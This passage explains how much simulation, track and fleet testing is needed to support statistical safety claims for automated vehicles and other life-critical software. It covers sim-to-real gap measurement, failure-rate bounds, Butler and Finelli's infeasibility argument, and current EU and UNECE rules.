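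### Measuring the gap between simulator and hardware

Even with the right inputs, the simulated car may brake differently from the real one. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) show in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* how a small modelling error can invalidate a guarantee. They tested a small wheeled robot's controller that was designed to allow for a gap between a simple mathematical model and the Gazebo simulator. The design assumed that the simulator always responds to a command in the same way, but Gazebo includes random noise, and the robot collided 44 times in 1,000 simulated runs from one starting point. Their new method measures the gap between the model's prediction and the simulator's average response, as a function of the robot's state and command. They assume that the simulator is close to reality and don't measure the gap between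 the simulator and the hardware.

In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022), Akella, Ubellacker and Ames measured the gap between model and hardware on a four-legged robot and on the wheeled robots of the Robotarium, a laboratory at Georgia Tech. They sent each robot to random places, gave it random commands and compared its movement over one time step with the model's prediction. By the same reasoning as the zero-failure rule, they could say with confidence $1-(1-\varepsilon)^N$ that a new difference exceeds the largest of $N$ measured differences with probability at most $\varepsilon$.

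On the Robotarium, the largest difference in 600 comparisons was 0.198 (in a measure that mixes metres and radians). With 95% confidence, the difference stays within that value in at least 99.5% of time steps. For the four-legged robot, the largest difference in 100 comparisons covers at least 97% of time steps at the same confidence. Akella and colleagues then added random disturbances up to the largest observed difference to every simulated step, and tried controllers until one succeeded in at least 99% of simulated scenarios, again with 95% confidence. On hardware, the wheeled robots succeeded in all 40 test runs and the four-legged robot in all 10.

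These results are encouraging, but they don't prove 99% success on hardware. The measured gap bounds the difference between simulation and hardware in 99.5% of single time steps, and a run may last 200 steps. If the steps were independent, the difference would stay within the gap for a whole run only 37% of the time. Showing that it does so in 99% of runs, without assuming independence, would take about 60,000 comparisons. The simulated disturbances were also independent from step to step, so they tend to cancel out, while a real robot with a worn wheel keeps drifting the same way. The hardware runs alone give an upper bound on the failure probability of 7% for the wheeled robots and 26% for the four-legged one.

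Comparing whole runs avoids the problem with time steps. *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) combines a simulated bound on how well a walking robot meets its requirement with a measured gap between simulator and hardware. For the braking car, suppose the engineers make 299 test-track runs with perception errors drawn from the operating distribution and repeat each in simulation. The real car stops closer to the obstacle than the simulated one by at most 0.4 metres. With 95% confidence, the shortfall is larger than that in at most 1% of runs. The simulated car has less than 0.4 metres to spare in 0.045% of runs, so

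$$p_{\text{real}} \le 0.045\% + 1\% = 1.045\%.$$

Almost all of this bound comes from the 299 real runs, and more simulation cannot reduce that part. Lowering it from 1% to 0.01% would take 29,956 paired runs, as many as testing the real car directly would require.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use paired runs to correct the simulator's average. Suppose a robot succeeds in 80% of a large number of simulated trials. In a smaller set of trials, each run both in simulation and in the real world, it succeeds in 75% of the simulated runs and 70% of the real ones. The simulator overestimates the success rate by 5 percentage points in the paired trials, so subtracting 5 points from 80% gives a corrected estimate of 75%. A confidence interval that accounts for both samples is valid however inaccurate the simulator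 is, provided the environments in both samples come from the same distribution.

They tested this on a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down, scoring each trial from 0 to 1. With 60 paired evaluations and 700 additional simulated ones, the 90% interval for the average score was 0.160 wide, compared with 0.187 from the real trials alone. By their measure, getting the same precision without simulation would have taken over 25% more real trials, and the figure for a second controller was over 20%. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72 and 0.59 in these experiments. In a third, where the correlation was close to zero, the simulator didn't help. The extra simulated objects came from a public library rather than from the same source as the real ones, so the method's main assumption may not fully hold. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same kind of correction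 for fine manipulation tasks.

Saving a quarter of the trials helps when each one takes a person several minutes, but it doesn't make rare failures measurable. Sixty real trials without a failure limit the failure probability only to about 5%, and the correction can't remove an error that doesn't appear in any of the 60 pairs.

### Harms that the requirement leaves out

A bound covers only what is defined as a failure in the requirement. In 300 runs of a commercial truck planner under diffusion-based noise, Warner and colleagues found nine collisions and ten near-misses. In each near-miss, the truck came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, based on the speeds and distances at that moment. If the requirement forbids only collisions, all ten would pass.

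A pass can also be uninformative. Li and colleagues describe a car that approaches a green light at a distance and speed that let it drive through without adjusting anything. The car passes whether it checked the light or ignored it.

Engineers can check more requirements without doing more runs. If they count a run as clean only when it meets all of ten requirements, 29,956 clean runs bound the probability of breaking at least one of them at 1 in 10,000. They can also check stored runs against a requirement added later, as long as they recorded the signals it needs. But checking more requirements won't reveal that sudden braking causes rear-end collisions if the simulation contains no car behind the braking car.

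### After a software update

Suppose the engineers have bounded the failure probability of version 2.3 and now want to release version 2.4. The new failure probability satisfies

$$p_{2.4} \le p_{2.3} + \Pr(\text{2.4 fails where 2.3 passed}).$$

Estimating the last term by running both versions takes at least as many runs as testing version 2.4 from scratch. The engineers save runs only if they can prove that the update has no effect in most conditions. Suppose the changed code runs only when the wipers are on, which is 2% of drives. To keep the added risk below 1 in 10,000, version 2.4 must fail in at most 0.5% of those drives, which 598 clean runs with the wipers on would show with 95% confidence. If the old bound was 1 in 10,000, the new one is 2 in 10,000, with 90% confidence that the old bound and the 0.5% limit both hold.

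This requires access to the source code and a reliable argument that the changed part can't affect anything else. Retraining a neural network may change any of its outputs, so the engineers would have to start again.

### What a counterexample needs instead

Falsification avoids several of these difficulties because it needs no operating distribution and can treat an unpredictable driver's choices as more inputs to search over. It still needs a realistic range for those inputs. According to Li and colleagues, most methods that generate critical tests ignore what the vehicle can physically do, and so reject good systems. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If the search may place a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, it will find a collision that no braking software could prevent.

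A counterexample also proves a failure only in the simulator, so engineers have to replay it on the real system, for instance on a test track with a soft dummy as the obstacle. If the real car fails too, they have a confirmed defect, however inaccurate the simulator is elsewhere. If the car passes, the result is less conclusive. Badithela and colleagues note that small changes in lighting or placement can make repeated real trials from the same starting point end differently. If a failure occurs in one replay out of ten on average, engineers need 29 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

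### Designing to a sensor specification

For their truck tests, Warner and colleagues treated their noise model as a specification, an upper limit on how noisy the sensors may be. They didn't measure the real sensor noise, which they describe as expensive to characterise and specific to each hardware configuration. They argue that a sensor that meets the specification produces disturbances no larger than the simulated ones, so the truck should be at least as safe as in the tests.

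This replaces a difficult measurement with a pass-or-fail check on each sensor, which suits a company that buys sensors from several suppliers. The approach is conservative only if the specification limits more than the standard deviation. For example, if the braking car's sensor errors follow the Student's t-distribution from the table above, the car fails 15 times in 10,000 instead of once, even with a standard deviation of 0.9, below the simulated value of 1. The specification also has to limit how often errors exceed each size, including very large ones, and it has to limit lasting bias because the simulated noise is independent from one moment to the next.

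The engineers must also show that smaller errors never make the system less safe. This is true of the braking car with its single threshold, but not of every system. The earlier bug, for example, occurred only when the perception error was within 0.06 of zero. A sensor twice as precise produces such errors more often, which raises the failure rate from 4.8% to 9.6%.

Real driving software can behave this inconsistently. Li and colleagues call an autopilot rational if passing a difficult test implies that it also passes easier ones. They tested eight open autopilots for this property and a related one, which requires an autopilot that completes a manoeuvre to also complete it when started from any point along the way. Most didn't satisfy these properties. Engineers who rely on a noise specification should therefore test at several noise levels below the limit, including zero.

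## How much testing a given safety claim needs

The braking car's limit of 1 in 10,000 applies to a single run, in which the car approaches one obstacle. Regulators' figures and accident statistics are usually given in deaths per hour or per mile. To compare the two, engineers have to know how often the car meets such an obstacle.

### From failures per run to failures per hour

Suppose a car meets situation $s$ on average $r_s$ times per hour and fails with probability $p_s$ each time. Its failure rate per hour is then

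$$\lambda = \sum_s r_s\,p_s.$$

The table applies this to a car with three risky situations, using invented frequencies.

| Situation | How often the car meets it | Chance of failure each time | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in closely | once in 10 hours | 1 in 2.5 million | $4 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Obstacle at a misjudged distance | once in 2,000 hours | 1 in 10,000 | $5 \times 10^{-8}$ |
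| Person on a motorway at night | once in a million hours | 1 in 100 | $1 \times 10^{-8}$ |

The total is $10^{-7}$, or one failure in 10 million hours. Obstacles contribute half of it, although cut-ins are 200 times as common.

Engineers who test each row separately need 7.5 million clean runs for the cut-ins, 29,956 for the obstacles and 299 for the person on the motorway. Sampling all the situations together, in proportion to how often they occur, takes fewer runs. The car meets about one risky situation every ten hours, so $10^{-7}$ failures per hour is about 1 failure in a million encounters, and 3 million clean runs are enough. Only about 30 of those runs involve a person on the motorway, so the full set supports a claim about the total failure rate but very little about that row.

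The 3 million runs can replace 30 million hours of driving because the simulator skips the uneventful hours. This works only if the list of situations is complete. If engineers record a million hours of ordinary traffic and find no situation missing from the list, unlisted situations could still occur up to 3 times in a million hours, at 95% confidence. If the car failed in all of them, its failure rate would be 30 times the intended limit. Ruling that out takes 30 million recorded hours, but human drivers can supply the recordings. With 100,000 ordinary cars carrying suitable sensors, each driven an hour a day, this would take about ten months.

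For a limit on deaths, the engineers must also multiply each term by the average number of deaths per failure. If one failure in 100 kills one person, a limit of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour allows $10^{-5}$ failures per hour, and they need only a hundredth of the runs. That average has to come from crash data, because a requirement that only detects collisions doesn't measure how many people die in them.

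### Hours without a failure

If failures occur at a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance of none in $t$ hours is $e^{-\lambda t}$. Setting this to 5% gives the exposure needed for 95% confidence:

$$t = \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}.$$

This is the zero-failure rule with hours in place of runs.

| Limit on failures per hour | Hours without a failure | One vehicle, day and night | 1,000 vehicles, day and night |
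|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the same calculation to miles driven. An automated fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles.

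### The argument that testing cannot show such rates

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli argued that no practical amount of testing can establish the failure rates that aviation demands. Their example allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, or an average of 10 billion hours between failures. At that rate, one test unit would take about 1.14 million years to produce a single failure. Ten thousand units would take 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought the cost of such systems would rarely allow more than ten.

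They also considered reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the bugs testers have already found and fixed. In one experiment they cite, the failure probability of a program fell from 98% per input to 0.08% over six recorded stages of bug removal. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate of about 3 failures in $10^{15}$ inputs. Finding the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years at ten inputs per second.

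Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, raises a further objection to these models because the last fix may have introduced a new fault, and the record from before that fix can't rule this out. The cautious course is to treat the repaired program as new and restart the count. He also cites data on large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing one of these faults makes almost no difference to reliability, but there may be very many of them.

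Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini put the problem in Bayesian terms, also in 1993. Suppose a system has run for $t_0$ hours without a failure and every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand. The chance that it survives another $t$ hours is

$$\int_0^\infty t_0\,e^{-\lambda t_0}\,e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

For $t = t_0$ this probability is one half, so a year without failure gives only an even chance of another. Reducing the risk of failure on a ten-hour flight to one in a billion takes 10 billion failure-free hours, the same figure as Butler and Finelli's.

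Neither argument rules out such reliable systems. Littlewood notes that recent civil aircraft had met the claims made for them, but their operators learned this from years of service, and the evidence before deployment was much weaker. DO-178B, the 1992 aviation software standard, sets no numerical limit on software errors because no method was found that could support one with enough confidence.

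The main replies each reject a different premise of Butler and Finelli's argument.

| Reply | Premise it rejects |
|---|---|
| Combine testing with earlier evidence | Test results are the only evidence |
| Run a large fleet | Only a few copies can run at once |
| Simulate | An hour of evidence takes an hour |
| Use rare-event estimation | Failures must appear at their natural frequency |

### Adding earlier evidence

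Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, from code reviews, partial proofs or the record of similar products. They can use this knowledge in a conservative Bayesian argument by stating one belief and then assuming the least favourable prior that agrees with it. This way they don't need to specify a full prior, which would be hard to defend.

Suppose the limit is $L$ failures per hour, and the engineers are confident to degree $\theta$ that the true rate is at most $L/10$. The least favourable prior puts the good systems at exactly $L/10$ and all the others just above $L$, where clean hours do least to distinguish them from good ones. After $t$ hours without a failure,

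$$\Pr(\lambda \le L) \;\ge\; \frac{\theta\,e^{-Lt/10}}{\theta\,e^{-Lt/10} + (1-\theta)\,e^{-Lt}}.$$

The table gives the clean hours needed to bring this probability to 95% when $L$ is $10^{-7}$.

| Confidence before testing | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57 million |
| 50% | 33 million |
| 90% | 8.3 million |
| 95% | none |

Without any prior belief, an ordinary 95% confidence bound takes 30 million hours of testing. Engineers who are 90% sure of the claim beforehand need 8.3 million hours, which is nearly three quarters less but still close to a thousand years for one vehicle. Engineers who start out 95% sure need no tests, because their prior belief already meets the target. Earlier evidence therefore shortens the test by a moderate factor unless it is strong enough to almost establish the claim by itself.

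It helps more with the weaker claim that the next period will also be free of failures. Suppose the engineers are 90% sure that the software has no fault that could ever cause a failure. Under the least favourable prior, after $t_0$ hours without a failure, the chance of another $t_0$ hours without one is at least 97%. If they are only 50% sure, it is at least 83%. An operator could use this to expand a fleet in stages, limiting each stage to about as many hours as the fleet has already completed.

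Littlewood describes a way to use the same idea in the design. The Sizewell B nuclear plant in England has a software protection system of about 100,000 lines, backed up by a much simpler hard-wired one. Nobody would believe that the large system is perfect, but the small one might be. If the large system's failures are independent of whether the small one has a flaw, then

$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) \;\le\; \Pr(\text{large system fails}) \times \Pr(\text{small system is flawed}).$$

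If the first factor is $10^{-4}$ and the second is $10^{-2}$, their product is $10^{-6}$. At 99% confidence, showing $10^{-4}$ directly takes about 46,000 demands without a failure, and showing $10^{-6}$ directly would take about 4.6 million.

This kind of independence is easier to defend than the assumption that two complex programs fail independently, which experiments have contradicted. Separate teams make similar mistakes, and some inputs are hard for any program. But the $10^{-2}$ is an expert judgement that testing can't easily check. The argument could also fail in a car if the main braking software and a simple emergency brake read the same distance sensor, because a large perception error would defeat both even if the backup's code had no bugs.

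### Using a fleet as the test

Car makers can run far more copies of a system than Butler and Finelli considered. A million cars, each driving an hour a day, accumulate 3 billion hours in about eight years. But these cars are already carrying passengers, so the public takes the risk before the evidence is available.

The table shows what a fleet can claim about deaths if it has caused none.

| Miles without a death | Upper limit on deaths per 100 million miles, at 95% confidence |
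|---|---|
| 50 million | 6.0 |
| 100 million | 3.0 |
| 275 million | 1.09 |
| 1 billion | 0.30 |

A fleet that has driven 100 million miles without a death can't yet show that it matches the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. It would need 275 million miles without a death, which a fleet only moderately safer than people is unlikely to reach. If its true rate is half the human one, it has a 22% chance. A fleet with three deaths would need about 710 million miles in total to support the same limit. Measuring a death rate near the human one to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles.

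Claims about more frequent harms require much less test driving. For a type of crash 100 times as common as a death, 2.75 million miles without such a crash are enough to show that a fleet matches the human rate. Human drivers would have about 109 such crashes over 100 million miles, so a fleet with half as many would be clearly distinguishable from them. This result supports a claim about that type of crash, but extending it to deaths assumes that automated driving reduces both by a similar proportion. A system could well avoid most minor crashes and still handle a few severe ones badly.

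For a fair comparison, the human crash rate also has to come from roads similar to those the fleet drives on and use the same definition of a crash.

Software updates divide the mileage further. A fleet of 1,000 taxis that each run ten hours a day accumulates about 300,000 hours a month. If the operator releases new software every month, each version's record can support a failure-rate limit no lower than 1 in 100,000 hours. Combining the records of several versions bounds only their average failure rate.

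### What simulation costs

Simulation rejects the premise that an hour of evidence takes an hour. Butler and Finelli anticipated this reply. They calculated that if the software processes $K$ inputs per hour and each takes $R$ hours to test, the expected testing time before a failure is about

$$\frac{R\,K\,t}{P}$$

for a failure probability $P$ over a mission of $t$ hours. A flight controller that reads ten inputs a second gains nothing, because testing each input takes as long as flying through it. A system with one input a day that testers can check in a tenth of a second would need only 1.3 years, even at one failure in a billion missions. They thought that systems this slow fell outside their subject.

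A driving simulator that jumps from one risky encounter to the next makes a car behave much more like the slow system. In the commercial truck tests, Warner and colleagues ran 2,000 random simulations of a cut-in in 26 hours and 14 minutes on a cloud machine that cost $1.20 an hour, which works out to 47 seconds and 1.6 cents per run. If a risky encounter occurs once in ten hours of driving, the simulator covers the driving about 760 times faster than real time.

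| Limit per run, at 95% confidence | Clean runs | Machine-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 390 | $470 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 39,000 | $47,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 39 million | $47 million |

The prices cover only the computing for one scenario. A thousand machines would finish the runs in the second row in under two days, while 10,000 machines would need over five months for those in the third. For the car with three risky situations, $47,000 would pay for enough runs to bound its simulated failure rate at $10^{-7}$ per hour, if the other situations cost as much to simulate as a cut-in. Simulating all 30 million hours in real time instead would cost about $36 million at the same hourly price.

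Simulations that skip the quiet hours can miss some bugs. Butler and Finelli note that a design flaw may corrupt a program's internal state and affect later outputs. A bug that builds up over six hours of driving will not appear in a simulation that restarts the software for every encounter, so engineers also need some long runs.

This much testing is far more practical for small pieces of software. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) reports a test set-up that ran 320 cases per second on each processor core, with most of that time spent checking whether the answer was right. At that speed, 32 cores could run the 4.61 million tests needed to bound the probability of failure at one in a million, with 99% confidence, in under eight minutes. In less than four hours, they could try every possible input to a program that takes three 8-bit numbers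 and three yes-or-no flags. Ashmore accepts that the same bound per hour of operation, as used for real-time software, would need 4.61 million hours of testing, which is barely plausible.

Rare-event estimation can lower the cost again. In the braking example, subset simulation could estimate a failure probability of one in a billion from 8,200 runs, which would cost about $130 at the truck study's prices instead of $47 million. But this would be only an estimate, and a bound that covers unknown failure regions still needs about as many random runs as before. The method therefore fully overcomes Butler and Finelli's objection only where the engineers can prove that failures are confined to certain inputs.

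Finding collisions cost Warner and colleagues even less. Once trained, their two search methods needed 2 cents and 52 cents of computing per collision.

### What regulators ask for

A footnote in the European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) suggests $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion for bringing fully automated vehicles to market. The figure is based on current accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Manufacturers may use other measures if they can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, meaning no more risk than a manually driven vehicle in comparable service.

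The American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about $3.3 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour at an average of 30 miles per hour, so the European figure is about three times stricter. In its comments on the draft rules, the European Transport Safety Council asked for a level of safety above the current accident record, and for serious injuries to count as well as deaths. Counting serious injuries would also make the target easier to check, because they are more frequent than deaths.

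The footnote gives no confidence level. Showing at 95% confidence that the target is met takes 30 million hours of operation without a death. That many hours would be hard to collect under the EU's small-series rules, which allow at most 1,500 registrations a year of each vehicle type, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). A fleet of 1,500 vehicles running ten hours a day would need about five and a half years. The regulation also adds technical rules for automated valet parking, as a step towards lifting the limit for that use, but leaves the $10^{-7}$ figure unchanged.

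The physical tests, by contrast, check that the vehicle can do the task at all. The 2022 regulation requires authorities to carry out or witness a list of them, including lane keeping for at least five minutes. Five minutes without a failure rule out only failure rates above 36 per hour. The regulation also specifies some collisions that a vehicle must avoid. For example, when another vehicle cuts in and an automated car with belted passengers is closing on it at 60 km/h, the car must avoid the collision if more than 1.64 seconds remain before impact and the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. Engineers can turn such a rule directly into a requirement for simulated runs, and the rule excludes collisions that no car could avoid.

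Manufacturers may use simulation as evidence for approval, but not as the only evidence. They must keep every simulator version that produced certification data, describe the variance of any random models and be able to repeat a random run exactly. They must also compare the simulator with the real world and justify the difference they consider tolerable. This justification is probably the most important duty for a statistical claim, because a tolerance that is acceptable for checking lane keeping may be far too large for estimating a failure probability of one in a million.

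On 24 June 2026, the United Nations' vehicle standards forum approved the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, as reported in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists it as number 185. The regulation relies on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk.

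A companion text, the Global Technical Regulation, takes the same approach. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley, notes that the January draft didn't prescribe a single performance figure. A proposed amendment from June, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document each simulation toolchain's purpose and limitations. A safety case can include a statistical bound, but the manufacturer then has to choose the limit and defend it.

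### When more runs stop helping

At the truck study's prices, $1,000 buys about 63,500 simulation runs, enough to put an upper limit of 1 in 21,000 on the simulated failure probability. More runs substantially strengthen the claim about the road only if the simulator's own error is smaller than that. Showing this would take about 63,500 paired runs on a test track. A team that can afford only 299 paired runs could match their precision with less than $5 of simulation.

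For most claims about a car in a particular situation, the validity of the model therefore becomes an obstacle long before the number of runs does. This also holds for a limit of $10^{-7}$ per hour when the simulator can skip the uneventful hours. The computing may cost less than an engineer's salary, but the frequencies of the situations, the tails of the sensor errors and the completeness of the list of situations all need evidence from real traffic.

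In other cases, the main obstacle is the number of runs. This happens when a claim limits the probability of failure to one in a billion per run, at least with a simulator as slow as the truck's. It also happens when a test has to run in real time on the actual hardware, where Butler and Finelli's figures still apply almost unchanged. The number of runs is also the main obstacle for a team that only wants to compare two software versions in the same simulator, since it makes no claim about the road. For small programs like Ashmore's, testers run the real code, so there is no vehicle model to doubt, but they still need the right distribution of inputs unless they can test every input.

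Sizewell B shows that running many tests doesn't make up for their being unrepresentative. The plant's owners first wanted to claim that the protection software would fail at most once in 10,000 demands. The software was tested intensively before licensing, but the tests didn't represent the demands it would meet in operation, so they couldn't directly support a failure probability. Experts weighed the tests with the other evidence and accepted a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands, which a review of the whole plant's safety found sufficient. Statistical testing on the scale needed to support the one-in-10,000 claim was done later.

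Practitioners' priorities seem consistent with the arithmetic, though the evidence is a tiny sample. Song and colleagues had five people at one large car maker rate testing challenges from 1 to 5 by importance and urgency. Validating the simulator and managing the gap between simulation and reality scored 4.2, while finding a number that defines "enough testing" scored 2.8.
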